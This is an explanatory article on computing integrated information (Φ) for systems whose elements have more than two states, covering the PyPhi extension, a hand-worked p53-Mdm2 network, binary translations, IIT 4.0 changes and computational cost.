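# Computing integrated information (Φ) for systems whose elements have more than two states

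## What Φ measures, and what changes when elements have more than two states

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Tononi and his colleagues start with the properties they think every experience has, rather than with facts about brains or behaviour, and work out what a physical system would need to be like to account for those properties. They conclude that an experience is identical with the structure of causes and effects that a system has within itself, so long as that structure does not reduce to what the system's parts would have separately. Φ ("big phi") measures that irreducibility. On this view, a system with a Φ of zero is only a collection of parts and has no experience of its own.

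The theory's "postulates" are its requirements for such a system. The system must have causal power (existence), and have it over itself (intrinsicality). Its parts must have causal power within the whole (composition). The system's power must be specific (information), must not reduce to the power of the parts (integration), and must belong to one definite set of elements, the set for which it is greatest (exclusion). Each postulate corresponds to a step in a calculation, and one can do the calculation without accepting the claim about consciousness. Researchers have also used Φ as a general measure of complexity and applied the framework to biological questions.

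*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) presented the Python package of that name, the theory's reference software. To keep the program simpler and faster, it accepted only binary elements, which are either on or off. Binary elements represent a logic gate well, but they work less well for a protein that acts on one target at a moderate concentration and on another only at a high one, or for a neuron whose bursts carry a different message from its slow firing. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020) therefore extended PyPhi to elements with any finite number of states. The mathematics already covered any system that moves in discrete steps through a finite set of states, and Krohn and Ostwald had published a general formulation in 2017.

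### From transition probabilities to Φ

The calculation starts from a transition probability matrix (TPM), a table with a row for each state the system can be in now and a column for each state it can be in one step later. Each cell gives the probability of that transition. Filling in the table means setting the system to each possible state in turn and recording what follows. All starting states count equally, so Φ depends partly on how the system would behave in states it would seldom or never reach if left alone.

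IIT also requires that elements influence one another only from one step to the next, never within a step. Write s for the system's current state and x₁, …, xₙ for the next states of its n elements. The requirement, called conditional independence, is then:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | s) = P(x₁ | s) × P(x₂ | s) × … × P(xₙ | s)

Two elements that switch on or off at random, but always together, break this rule. Each is on half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives ¼ for each of the four combinations. But "both on" and "both off" each have probability ½, and the mixed cases never occur. Such a table means the model has left something out, perhaps a common cause or a finer time step, which the modeller has to add before calculating Φ.

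A mechanism is any set of one or more elements in their current states. A purview is any set of elements, possibly the same ones, whose past or next state the mechanism might constrain. A three-element system has seven candidate mechanisms to test (three single elements, three pairs and the whole), each with seven candidate purviews for its cause and seven for its effect.

For each pairing, the program computes a repertoire, which is a probability distribution over the purview's states. To get the effect repertoire, it holds the mechanism's elements in their current state, sets all other elements at random with equal chances, and calculates the probabilities of the purview's next states. To get the cause repertoire, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each past state of the purview given the mechanism's current state, treating all past states as equally likely beforehand.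 A randomised element sends separate noise down each of its connections, because shared noise would create correlations unrelated to the mechanism. Mayner and colleagues give an example with three logic gates, A, B and C, in which A is currently on. A could not have come on if B and C were both off, so its cause repertoire over all three gates excludes the two past states in which both were off and leaves the other six equally likely.

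Small phi (φ) measures how much of a repertoire depends on the mechanism being whole. The program splits the mechanism and the purview into parts, replaces the connections between the parts with noise, and computes the repertoire again. If some split changes nothing, the mechanism was never more than those parts and φ is zero. Otherwise φ is the distance between the intact and the split repertoire under whichever split changes it least. The program repeats this for every purview and keeps the purview with the highest φ, once for causes and once for effects:

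φ(cause) = max over purviews [ min over partitions (distance between intact and split cause repertoires) ]

φ(effect) = max over purviews [ min over partitions (distance between intact and split effect repertoires) ]

φ = the smaller of φ(cause) and φ(effect)

Because φ is the smaller of the two values, it is zero for a set of elements that affects the system but isn't affected by it, or the reverse. The cause-effect structure consists of all mechanisms with φ above zero, each with its cause, its effect and its φ. These items were formerly called "concepts" and are now called "causal distinctions".

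To compute Φ from the cause-effect structure, the program divides the elements into two groups and cuts every connection from one group to the other, leaving connections in the opposite direction intact. It recomputes the structure from the altered TPM, and repeats this for every division in both directions. Φ is the amount the structure changes under the cut that changes it least. A system without feedback between its parts therefore has a Φ of zero, because at least one of the one-way cuts removes no connections. In the three-gate example, six of the seven candidate mechanisms have φ above zero, the cut that changes the structure least removes the connections from A and B to C, and Φ is 1.92 under the 2014 version of the theory.

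A complete analysis would then repeat these steps for each subset of the elements and keep the one with the highest Φ, as the exclusion postulate requires. Gomez and colleagues mostly skipped this step because they wanted to compare whole systems. They computed Φ for the full set of elements, whether or not a smaller set would have scored higher.

### Why binary elements fit in a smaller table

Conditional independence greatly reduces storage when all elements are binary. The program can rebuild the whole matrix from the probabilities for single elements, and an element's probabilities of being on and off add up to one, so it only has to store one "on" probability per element for each current state. For n binary elements, this table has 2ⁿ rows and n columns, while the full matrix has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. With ten elements, the table has 10,240 entries and the full matrix has 1,048,576.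 In PyPhi, the compact table is in "state-by-node" form and the full matrix is in "state-by-state" form.

If every element has the same number of states, M, something similar still works: a regular block of numbers with one entry for each system state, each element and each of the element's M possible next states. Mixed systems do not fit such a block, because a three-state element needs three entries where its binary neighbour needs two. Gomez and colleagues therefore went back to the full S × S matrix, where S is the product of the elements' state counts:

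S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ

Along with that matrix, the user must supply a list called `num_states_per_node`, because the matrix alone does not determine what the elements are. A 16 × 16 matrix could describe four binary elements or two four-state elements, which have the same overall dynamics but usually different values of Φ. For the p53-Mdm2 protein network, which has one three-state and two binary elements, the list is [3, 2, 2] and the matrix is 12 × 12. The rows and columns must also follow PyPhi's ordering convention, in which the first element's state changes fastest as one reads down the rows.

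With the full matrix, the program isolates part of a system by combining rows or columns, an operation called marginalization. Suppose a system has a three-state element T and a binary element U, so its matrix is 6 × 6. To ignore U's next state, the program adds the columns that differ only in U, which leaves one column for each of T's three next states. To ignore U's current state, it averages the rows that differ only in U, which is equivalent to setting U at random. The result is a 3 × 3 table of how T's current state affects its next state. Extra states change only the number of rows and columns combined at each step.

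Besides its size, a drawback of the full matrix is that it can describe systems that violate conditional independence, which the compact table cannot. PyPhi's *Transition probability matrix conventions* page warns that converting such a matrix to compact form may lose information. The 2018 program checks for violations and stops with an error if it finds one. Anyone who builds a matrix from measurements should make the same check before trusting a value of Φ.

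### How the extension measures a difference

So far "distance between repertoires" has had no definition, and the choice matters. IIT 3.0, the version that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published in 2014, used the earth mover's distance. This is the least work that it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of elements whose state has to change. Gomez and colleagues used the absolute intrinsic difference:

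D(p, q) = max over purview states of | p × log₂(p / q) |

Here p is a state's probability in the intact repertoire and q its probability in the split one. The factor p in front of the logarithm gives more weight to states that are more probable in the intact repertoire. If the intact mechanism raises a state's probability from ½ to 1, the difference is 1, but raising it from ¼ to ½, also a doubling, gives a difference of only ½. Because the formula takes a maximum, it also picks out a single state of the purview, which is taken to be the mechanism's specific cause or effect.

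The measure has a practical advantage for elements with more than two states because it doesn't require defining how far apart two states are. The earth mover's distance, which the extension does not support, requires such a definition, and for an element with three levels it isn't obvious whether a change from 0 to 2 should count as larger than a change from 0 to 1.

Φ can be calculated by hand for two elements, A and B, that each take on the state the other had one step earlier. Suppose both are binary and A is on. B will then be on at the next step with probability 1. Without the connection from A to B, that probability would be ½, so A's φ on the effect side is 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1. A's φ on the cause side is also 1, because A can only be on if B was on. B has a φ of 1 for the same reasons. The pair AB has a φ of 0, because its repertoire is the product of the repertoires of A and B. Cutting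 the connection from A to B removes A's effect and B's cause, which reduces both φ values to zero. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same result, so Φ is 2.

If each element has three states and the wiring stays the same, severing A from B lowers the probability from 1 to ⅓, each φ becomes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and Φ rises to about 3.17. Knowing an element's state now rules out two alternatives instead of one. This is the most favourable case, in which every state affects what happens next, and that may not hold in real systems.

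Three further settings affect the published numbers. For φ, the program searched only partitions of a mechanism and its purview into at most three parts, which PyPhi's *Multi-valued elements* page calls an approximation. Because φ is a minimum over partitions, this restriction can make it too high but never too low. For Φ, Gomez and colleagues added up the φ lost under the least damaging cut, whereas IIT 3.0 had applied the earth mover's distance to entire cause-effect structures. They also assumed that a cut never creates new mechanisms, so the program did not have to retest every candidate mechanism after each cut. According to Mayner and colleagues, this shortcut is often accurate, but it can make Φ too high or too low.

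### IIT 4.0 and the state of the software

These settings place the extension between IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0. Gomez and colleagues started from IIT 3.0 and adopted some changes that their group was already preparing for the next version, which *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) later set out in full. IIT 4.0 kept the intrinsic difference but modified it to count only states that a mechanism makes more likely. The absolute value in the earlier formula also counted states that the mechanism made less likely. IIT 4.0 made a larger change to its treatment of the system as a whole.

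IIT 4.0 has two system-level quantities in place of one. The first, φₛ ("system phi"), measures irreducibility directly, without going through the cause-effect structure. For the effect side, one finds the next state for which the system's current state has the most intrinsic information, and compares that state's probability before and after a partition:

φ(effect) = p × log₂(p / q), or zero if that is negative

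Here p is the probability in the intact system and q the probability in the partitioned one. The cause side has nearly the same form, and φₛ is the smaller of the cause and effect values. The theory now uses φₛ to determine which set of elements counts as conscious. Φ now means the sum of the φ values of all distinctions in the cause-effect structure and of all "relations", which are overlaps between the causes and effects of different distinctions.

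| | IIT 3.0 (2014) | Gomez and colleagues (2020) | IIT 4.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between repertoires | Earth mover's distance | Absolute intrinsic difference | Intrinsic difference, increases in probability only |
| System partition | Two groups, connections cut one way | Two groups, connections cut one way | Two or more parts, each losing inputs, outputs or both |
| Meaning of Φ | Distance between intact and cut cause-effect structures | Total φ lost under the least damaging cut | Total φ of all distinctions and relations |
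| Quantity that selects the conscious set | Φ | Φ | φₛ |

The values of φₛ and Φ can differ greatly. In the three-element binary system on PyPhi's *Getting started* page, φₛ is 2.0 and Φ is 21.0, with six distinctions contributing 3.1 and sixty relations contributing 17.9. The present Φ is the sum of these contributions, whereas the Φ of 2020 measured the loss under a cut, so comparing their values would be meaningless. Conceptually, φₛ is closer to the older Φ, but it is calculated from different probabilities and partitions.

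IIT 4.0 still allows elements with any finite number of states in principle, but having more than two would require one adjustment. To choose the partition that determines a system's φₛ, Albantakis and colleagues divide the φₛ for each candidate partition by the largest value it could have, which they give as the number of connections the partition affects. That number is right for binary elements, because averaging over m unknown binary inputs can lower the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2ᵐ, a loss of m on the log₂ scale. If the inputs have k states each, the same reasoning gives m × log₂ k, so a system whose elements have different numbers of states needs a weighted count.

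The theory also limits the modeller's freedom to choose the number of states. Its exclusion postulate applies to the grain of a description, meaning the level of detail at which it divides a system into elements and states. The correct grain is the one with the highest φₛ. In principle, then, the modeller should decide whether an element has two states or five by calculating φₛ for each alternative and comparing the results.

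Current software makes that comparison awkward. Gomez and colleagues released their code as a separate "nonbinary" branch of PyPhi, which users install from GitHub, and the project's documentation recommends the faster binary program to anyone who doesn't need more than two states. In mid-2026, PyPhi's main branch held version 2.0, still in development, which implements IIT 4.0 and keeps IIT 3.0 as an option. The standard packaged release was still in the 1.x line. Version 1.2.0 dates from June 2019, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, so it predates the multi-valued extension.

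It is unclear from the project's own pages whether version 2.0 accepts multi-valued elements. In March 2023 a PyPhi collaborator, isacdaavid (2023), proposed replacing the single large matrix with a separate table for each element. That would remove the difficulty with mixed systems, since each table can have as many entries as its element has states. Users could define non-binary networks with the proposed code, but isacdaavid wrote that analysing them was still unsupported, because several other parts of the program assumed binary elements. The introduction to version 2.0 lists many features but does not mention multi-valued elements. PyPhi's *network* reference page describes only tables for two-state elements, but it may be out of date, since it uses the older term "network" where version 2.0 has "substrate". The version that the project documents for multi-valued elements is the nonbinary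 branch, with the settings of 2020. Someone who wants φₛ for a three-state element would have to test the 2.0 code first, ideally on a system small enough to check by hand.

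## A three-protein network worked by hand, and its on/off translations

Gomez and colleagues tried the extended program on a model of p53, a protein that regulates genes for halting cell growth, repairing DNA and triggering cell death. *Logical Modeling and Analysis of Cellular Regulatory Networks With GINsim 3.0* describes how p53 and a second protein, Mdm2, regulate each other. Mdm2 in the cell's nucleus speeds up the breakdown of p53 and blocks its action on genes. In turn, p53 activates the gene for Mdm2 but also hinders Mdm2 from entering the nucleus.

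Abou-Jaoudé, Ouattara and Kaufman published a model of this loop in 2009. It has three elements: P is the level of active p53, Mc is Mdm2 in the cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus), and Mn is Mdm2 in the nucleus. Mc and Mn are either absent (0) or present (1). P needs three levels, 0, 1 and 2, because p53 acts on Mn at a lower level than on Mc. The rules for the next step are:

- P becomes 2 if Mn = 0, and 0 if Mn = 1.
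- Mc becomes 1 if P = 2, and 0 otherwise.
- Mn becomes 0 if P is at least 1 and Mc = 0, and 1 otherwise.

The network therefore has four connections: Mn to P, P to Mc, P to Mn, and Mc to Mn.

Biologists who study such models usually let only one element change at a time, and by only one level. Gomez and colleagues instead applied all three rules at once, reasoning that the rules describe what each element does. Every state of the network is then followed by P = 0 or P = 2, never P = 1. The middle level still affects Φ because the calculation sets P to each of its three levels equally often.

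The calculation below is for the state (P, Mc, Mn) = (0, 0, 1), in which p53 is low and Mdm2 is in the nucleus. This state is a fixed point, because applying the three rules to it gives the same state again.

### The φ of each mechanism

A single element cannot be divided, so a single-element mechanism can only be separated from its whole purview. Its φ compares the probability of a purview state given the element's current state with the probability of the same purview state when the element's state is unknown. In the table, the arrows point from the second probability to the first.

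| Mechanism | Cause | φ(cause) | Effect | φ(effect) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0 | Mn was 1: ½ → 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 | Mc will be 0 and Mn will be 1: 4/9 → 1 | log₂(9/4) = 1.170 | 1 |
| Mc = 0 | P was 0 (or 1): ⅓ → ½ | ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 | Mn will be 0: ⅓ → ⅔ | ⅔ log₂ 2 = 0.667 | 0.292 |
| Mn = 1 | Mc was 1: ½ → ¾ | ¾ log₂(3/2) = 0.439 | P will be 0: ½ → 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 | 0.439 |

The 4/9 in the first row is the product of two separate probabilities, both ⅔. If P is random, Mc will be 0 with probability ⅔. Mn will be 0 only if P is at least 1 (probability ⅔) and Mc is 0 (probability ½), which has probability ⅓, so Mn will be 1 with probability ⅔.

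The program chooses the purview with the highest value, so the cause of Mn is Mc alone. P and Mc have six possible combinations of past states, and four of them lead to Mn = 1: P = 0 with either value of Mc, and P = 1 or P = 2 with Mc = 1. Mc is 1 in three of those four, so Mc alone gives ¾ log₂(3/2), or 0.439. P alone gives ½ log₂(3/2), or 0.292, because P is 0 in only two of the four. Both elements together give ¼ log₂(3/2), or 0.146, because the probability is spread over four equally likely states.

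That cause is "Mc was 1", although Mc was 0 in a network resting at its fixed point. The effect of Mc is "Mn will be 0", although Mn will stay at 1. If P is set at random, nuclear Mdm2 is likely to disappear when cytoplasmic Mdm2 is absent. Here it remains only because P is 0.

The four larger candidate mechanisms all have a φ of zero. P and Mc share no inputs, so the pair's cause repertoire is the product of their separate repertoires, and splitting the pair doesn't change it. The same applies to P and Mn. Mc and Mn share an input, P, and their joint cause is irreducible, but their joint effect is reducible because they act on different elements. For the set of all three, the cause is reducible because P's only input, Mn, feeds no other element. The cause-effect structure therefore consists of three single-element mechanisms with a total φ of 1.731.

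### Finding the least damaging cut

Three elements can be divided into two groups in three ways, and each division allows a cut in either direction. Two of the six cuts remove the same connection, which leaves five cases to compare:

| Connections removed | φ(P) after | φ(Mc) after | φ(Mn) after | Total φ lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mc to Mn | 1 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.439 |
| P to Mc | 0.585 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.708 |
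| P to Mn, Mc to Mn | 0.585 | 0 | 0 | 1.146 |
| P to Mc, P to Mn | 0 | 0 | 0.439 | 1.292 |
| Mn to P | 0 | 0.292 | 0 | 1.439 |

Cutting Mc off from Mn does the least damage. Mc no longer has an effect, so its φ of 0.292 disappears. Mn loses Mc as its cause but still has P, so its φ falls from 0.439 to 0.292, the value with P as the purview. Φ is the total loss, which is exactly ¾ log₂(3/2), or about 0.439. PyPhi's documentation gives 0.438722 for the same network and state.

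The match depends on searching all purviews again after the cut, so that Mn can switch from Mc to P. The pseudocode in Gomez and colleagues' paper skips this search and re-evaluates each mechanism on the purviews it had before the cut. Mn would then keep Mc as its purview and drop to a φ of zero, and the loss would be 0.292 + 0.439 = 0.731. With the old purviews, every other cut would still cause a larger loss, so Φ would come out at 0.731, two thirds too high. The documented output shows that the program does repeat the search. A worked example on PyPhi's *Magic Cuts* page does too, since it computes the structure of the cut system with the same routine as that of the intact one. Anyone who writes their own version should follow the program rather than the pseudocode.

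The assumption that a cut never creates new mechanisms causes no error in this network. The larger sets are not mechanisms because their elements lack shared inputs or shared outputs, and removing connections cannot create any.

### Three ways to replace P with on/off elements

Before the extension, computing Φ for this network required converting P into binary elements. Researchers who model gene regulation already had methods for this, since most of their software also accepts only on/off elements. All three methods that Gomez and colleagues examined replace P with two binary elements, P1 and P2.

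The oldest translation, Van Ham's from 1979, assigns one binary element to each threshold. P1 is on when P is at least 1, and P2 is on when P is 2. The levels 0, 1 and 2 become (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). No level corresponds to (0,1), since p53 cannot be above its upper threshold and below its lower one. Didier, Remy and Chaouiya (2011), in *Mapping multivalued onto Boolean dynamics*, proved that this is the only mapping, apart from cosmetic changes, that could preserve both the pattern of regulation and the dynamics.

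The unused states are often harmless in a simulation. Tonello (2017), in *On the conversion of multivalued to Boolean dynamics*, showed that if elements change one at a time and by one level, a network that starts in a meaningful state stays in meaningful states. But Φ also depends on unreachable states. P1, P2, Mc and Mn have 16 joint states, and Van Ham's method gives the next state for only 12. Each of the other four could lead to any of the 16, so the table can be completed in 16⁴ = 65,536 ways. Different completions can add different connections, and there is no biological reason to prefer one.

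Fauré and Kaji (2017), in *A circuit-preserving mapping from multilevel to Boolean dynamics*, closed the gap by giving every binary state a meaning. In their version the level of P is the number of its halves that are on, so (1,0) and (0,1) both stand for level 1, and P1 and P2 are interchangeable. The rules for the p53 network become:

- P1 and P2 both turn on if Mn is off, and both turn off if Mn is on.
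- Mc turns on if P1 and P2 are both on, and off otherwise.
- Mn turns off if at least one of P1 and P2 is on and Mc is off, and on otherwise.

These rules reproduce all 12 of Van Ham's transitions and supply the missing four. However, Fauré and Kaji's method assumes that an element either keeps its level, rises to its maximum or falls to zero, as P does in this model. If all elements update at once, as IIT requires, the method would turn a rule that raises an element from 0 to 1 into one that raises it to its maximum. The method can also create extra stable states. In Tonello's example, a single three-level element that always moves towards its middle level has one stable state, but its Fauré–Kaji version has two, (1,0) and (0,1).

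Tonello's own method keeps a one-to-one match between stable patterns and preserves feedback loops. It starts from a version of the rules in which levels change one step at a time. For the p53 network, P1 turns on if Mn is off or both halves of P are on, and P2 turns on if Mn is off and at least one half is on. The rules for Mc and Mn are the same as in Fauré and Kaji's version. When Mn is off and P is 0, P rises to 1, whereas the original rule sends it straight to 2. As a result, Tonello's version differs from the original table in four of the 12 states they share. This makes no difference for the method's intended use, in which elements change one at a time, but a calculation of Φ would use a binary network that no longer has the transitions of the network it replaces.

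### Φ before and after translation

Gomez and colleagues generated both binary versions with Fauré and Kaji's published script, then computed the cause-effect structure of each at the fixed point, which in binary form is (P1, P2, Mc, Mn) = (0, 0, 0, 1). Like the original network, the Fauré–Kaji version has only single-element mechanisms. Tonello's version has many multi-element mechanisms and a higher Φ.

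The pair P1P2 is an example of the larger mechanisms in Tonello's version. If both halves are off, P2 is certain to be off at the next step, but if only one of them is known to be off, the probability is ¾. Finding both halves off also gives a probability of ½ that both were off at the previous step, compared with ⅓ from P1 alone and ⅖ from P2 alone. The pair therefore gives information about both the previous and next states that neither half gives alone. The original network has no such pair, because P is a single element and does not act on itself, so the extra φ comes from the translation.

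Fauré and Kaji's version is simple enough to work out by hand in the same way as the original. The values that follow come from that arithmetic and are not quoted from Gomez and colleagues. If P1 is off, Mc will certainly be off and Mn will be on with probability ¾. With P1 random, those probabilities are ¾ and ⅝, or 15/32 together. The effect side of P1 is therefore:

φ(effect) = ¾ × log₂(¾ ÷ 15/32) = ¾ × log₂(8/5) = 0.509

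The cause of P1, that Mn was on, has a φ of 1, so φ(P1) is 0.509. The values for the other elements are 0.509 for P2, 0.277 for Mc and 0.542 for Mn.

The cut between Mc and Mn, which determined Φ in the original network, would now cause a loss of 0.548. Cutting P1 off from the elements it acts on causes a smaller loss. P1 loses its whole φ of 0.509, but P2 is unaffected, and Mc and Mn each keep enough of their inputs and outputs for their φ to stay the same. Cutting the connection into P1 also causes a loss of 0.509. Φ is therefore 0.509, compared with 0.439 for the original, so the binary version is more integrated by this measure. Its weakest point is now between one half of p53 and the rest of the network, a division that doesn't exist in the three-level model.

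In the Fauré–Kaji version, grouping P1 and P2 into one element and counting how many of them are on recovers the original network exactly. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues describe this version as a causally "fine-grained" implementation of the original. The same grouping fails for Tonello's version because its P1 and P2 follow different rules.

### A test on random networks

To see how far binarization distorts Φ beyond this one network, Gomez and colleagues generated 300 random networks, 100 in each of three classes. They computed Φ for each network and for both of its binary versions, with every element at 0. The table gives the correlation (r) between the original Φ and the Φ of each binary version.

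| States per element | System states, original and binary | Fauré–Kaji | Tonello |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 6 and 8 | r = 0.56 (p ≈ 0) | r = 0.24 (p = 0.015) |
| 4, 3 | 12 and 32 | r = 0.35 (p < 0.001) | r = 0.18 (p = 0.08) |
| 3, 3, 2 | 18 and 32 | r = 0.29 (p < 0.005) | r = 0.15 (p = 0.14) |

Fauré and Kaji's method does better in every class, but even at its best, its binary Φ is a weak substitute for the original. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for about 31% of the variation in the original Φ in the smallest class, and for only 12% and 8% in the other two. Tonello's method never gets above 6%. Some networks with a Φ of zero had binary versions with a positive Φ, and some with a positive Φ had binary versions with a Φ of zero. For IIT this is the worst kind of error, because it changes whether the system counts as a whole.

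The comparison between the two methods is less reliable than the comparison with the original. All 300 networks had rules of the kind Fauré and Kaji's method requires, in which elements stay put or go to an extreme. Tonello's method first changes such rules into stepwise ones, so it might have done better on networks whose levels already move one step at a time. With 100 networks in a class, each correlation also has a sampling error of roughly 0.1, so the gaps of 0.17 and 0.14 in the two larger classes could be partly due to chance.

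### Whether a faithful binary version always exists

Gomez and colleagues conjecture that every multi-valued network has a binary version that can be regrouped into the original, provided the binary rules may include randomness. In their example, two binary elements replace one three-state element, and (0,1) and (1,0) both stand for level 1. Whenever the original would move to level 1, the binary pair would move to (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability. This would cover a rise or fall to a middle level, which Fauré and Kaji's method cannot handle when all elements update at once.

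They give no proof, and the example conflicts with IIT's requirement of conditional independence. If each of the two binary elements turned on independently with probability ½, the pair would be at level 1 only half the time. The rules can guarantee that exactly one of two independent elements turns on only by fixing which one in advance, and then the two are no longer interchangeable. A third element could make the random choice one step earlier and pass it to both, but the binary network would then contain an element that corresponds to nothing in the original, and that element's connections would enter into the calculation of Φ.

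## What extra states do to Φ and to the cost of computing it

Gomez and colleagues also used the extended program to study how the number of states per element affects Φ in general. They generated 8,000 random TPMs and analysed ten classes of network, with 1,000 networks in each class. The networks had two to four elements with two to eight states each. Every TPM was deterministic, meaning each system state had exactly one successor. For each network, they computed Φ and the average φ of its mechanisms in one randomly chosen state.

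| States of each element | System states | Average number of mechanisms | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 5.35 | 7 |
| 3, 3 | 9 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 13.81 | 15 |
| 4, 4 (two classes) | 16 | 2.91 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 2, 2, 3, 5 | 60 | 14.95 | 15 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 8, 8 (two classes) | 64 | 3.00 | 3 |

With the number of elements fixed, more states per element raised both mean Φ and mean φ. Adding elements raised mean Φ but lowered mean φ, possibly because networks with more elements have more multi-element mechanisms, which tend to have low φ.

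The total number of system states did not determine Φ. Mean Φ was no higher for three ternary elements (27 states) than for four binary ones (16 states), and no higher for three four-state elements (64 states) than for the mixed four-element class (60 states). In both comparisons, the systems with more states have one fewer element and so about half as many possible mechanisms.

Random TPMs favour extra states. An element's next state usually depends on every element in the network, so nearly all candidate mechanisms are irreducible. Extra states also almost always have distinct effects. With three ternary elements, two levels of one element have identical effects only if nine pairs of rows in the TPM match, a 1 in 27⁹ chance, or about 1 in 7.6 trillion. Levels can be more alike in biological models. In the p53 network, for example, levels 1 and 2 of P differ only in their effect on Mc. Gomez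 and colleagues left networks with modular or grid-like wiring for future work, so their result doesn't show how much Φ an extra level would add in a sparsely connected system.

### The same dynamics with fewer elements

Two of the ten classes reused TPMs from other classes and changed only the division into elements. Gomez and colleagues read the 16 × 16 matrices of the four-element binary networks as describing two four-state elements, and the 64 × 64 matrices of networks with three four-state elements as describing two eight-state elements. The Φ values of the paired networks were significantly correlated, more strongly for the 64-state pairs, perhaps because their two readings differ by only one element.

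The two values can still differ greatly. Suppose four binary elements form two separate pairs, in which A and C copy each other and B and D copy each other. Φ is 0 because nothing connects the pairs. If we instead treat A and B as one four-state element, and C and D as another, the TPM is the same but describes two four-state elements that copy each other, so Φ is 2 × log₂ 4 = 4.

Albantakis and colleagues exclude this grouping in IIT 4.0 by requiring each unit of a system to be irreducible itself. Otherwise, they write, it would be possible to "make something out of nothing". A and B don't interact, so they cannot form a unit. The 2020 program doesn't check for this and accepts any list of elements the user supplies.

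### When an extra state lowers Φ

Gomez and colleagues also describe a model in which a finer description lowers Φ. Three neurons excite one another. A neuron fires in a 10-millisecond window if, in the previous window, it did not fire and at least one of the other two did. In 20% of cases, a firing neuron emits two spikes instead of one. Counting the spikes (0, 1 or 2) gave a lower Φ than recording only whether each neuron fired. This was true both in the state where two neurons have fired and the third has not, and on average over all states.

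The connection from one neuron, A, to another, B, shows why, if two spikes have the same effect as one. Suppose that A has just fired and that the model records only firing. B's current state is random, so B is ready to fire with probability ½, and if it is ready, A's input makes it fire. If A's state is unknown, B fires only when it is ready and either A or the third neuron has fired, which has probability ½ × ¾ = ⅜. The φ of A with B as its purview is therefore:

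½ × log₂(½ ÷ ⅜) = 0.21 bits

With three states, B is ready with probability only ⅓, because two of its three states mean that it has just fired. After a single spike from A, B emits one spike with probability ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.267 and two spikes with probability 0.067. If A's state is unknown, these probabilities are only one ninth lower, because A or the third neuron has fired in eight of their nine joint states. For the outcome in which B emits one spike, the difference is:

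0.267 × log₂(9/8) = 0.045 bits

The outcome in which B stays silent gives a slightly higher value, 0.052, because the absolute difference also counts outcomes that A's spike makes less likely. Either way, φ falls to about 0.05 bits, a quarter of its value with two states. Much of the loss comes from weighting all states equally, which gives a double spike the same weight as silence even though it occurs in only a fifth of firings.

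A pair of elements that copy each other shows when extra states help and when they hurt. If each has k states and the copying is exact, Φ is 2 × log₂ k. Now suppose that each element has K levels and that a modeller divides every level into m finer states. Each element still copies the other's level, but noise puts it in any of that level's m states with equal probability. Then:

Φ = (2 / m) × log₂ K

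With four levels, Φ is 4 if the levels are undivided, 2 if each is split in two, and close to zero if each is split very finely.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrated information theory* that it is uncertain whether the theory's quantities stay bounded as the number of states per component increases. Φ as Gomez and colleagues define it is unbounded, because under exact copying it grows with log₂ k, which has no upper limit. In a physical system, noise would probably stop the growth, because at some point additional states would only subdivide levels that the noise already blurs.

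### Choosing states for recorded neurons

In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) had to choose elements and states for recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. IIT predicts that Φ is lower during non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep, when people often lose consciousness, than during wakefulness or rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when dreams are more common.

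Onoda used only four elements, because the time and memory needed to compute Φ grow exponentially with the number of elements. Each element combined many neurons, either those in one layer of the visual cortex or a random quarter of those recorded. An element was on if any of its neurons fired within a time window, and off otherwise. The windows ranged from 10 to 100 milliseconds for mice and from 20 to 300 milliseconds for rats.

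In the visual cortex, Φ under IIT 4.0 was highest with windows of around 50 milliseconds and lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness. Neurons also fired less in NREM sleep. When Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, the difference between wakefulness and NREM sleep in the visual cortex was no longer statistically significant. In the frontal cortex, Φ in NREM sleep remained clearly lower than in REM sleep but only marginally lower than in wakefulness. The frontal result also depended on the window. Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in wakefulness with windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, and lower with windows between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

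The on/off rule may contribute to this sensitivity. The mouse recordings had about 78 neurons on average, so an element contained up to about 20, and it was in the same state whether one of them fired or all did. An intermediate level would keep some information about how many fired, but would require more data. REM sleep in the mice lasted about 12 minutes per recording, or roughly 14,500 windows of 50 milliseconds. That gives an average of 57 observed transitions per cell of a 16 × 16 matrix. With three states per element, the matrix would be 81 × 81 and the average would be about two.

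Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic objection to applying Φ to brains. The formulas use the probability of the next state given only the present one. If earlier states also matter, as they do in typical models of brain activity, those probabilities are not uniquely defined. A transition matrix estimated from spikes still gives a value of Φ, but it is the value for a model without memory, and no one has shown how much it differs from a value for the brain itself.

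### Running time and memory

The extended program is slower even when every element is binary. On a laptop with a four-core processor, Gomez and colleagues needed about 32 seconds to analyse 100 three-element binary systems with the original program and about 72 seconds with the extended one. They put the practical limit for both programs at 10 to 12 elements.

Mayner and colleagues give the running time of the original program as O(n × 53ⁿ) for n elements. When they ran it on 32 processor cores, it took about 1 second to analyze a ring of three elements, 16 seconds for a ring of five and 2.75 hours for a ring of seven.

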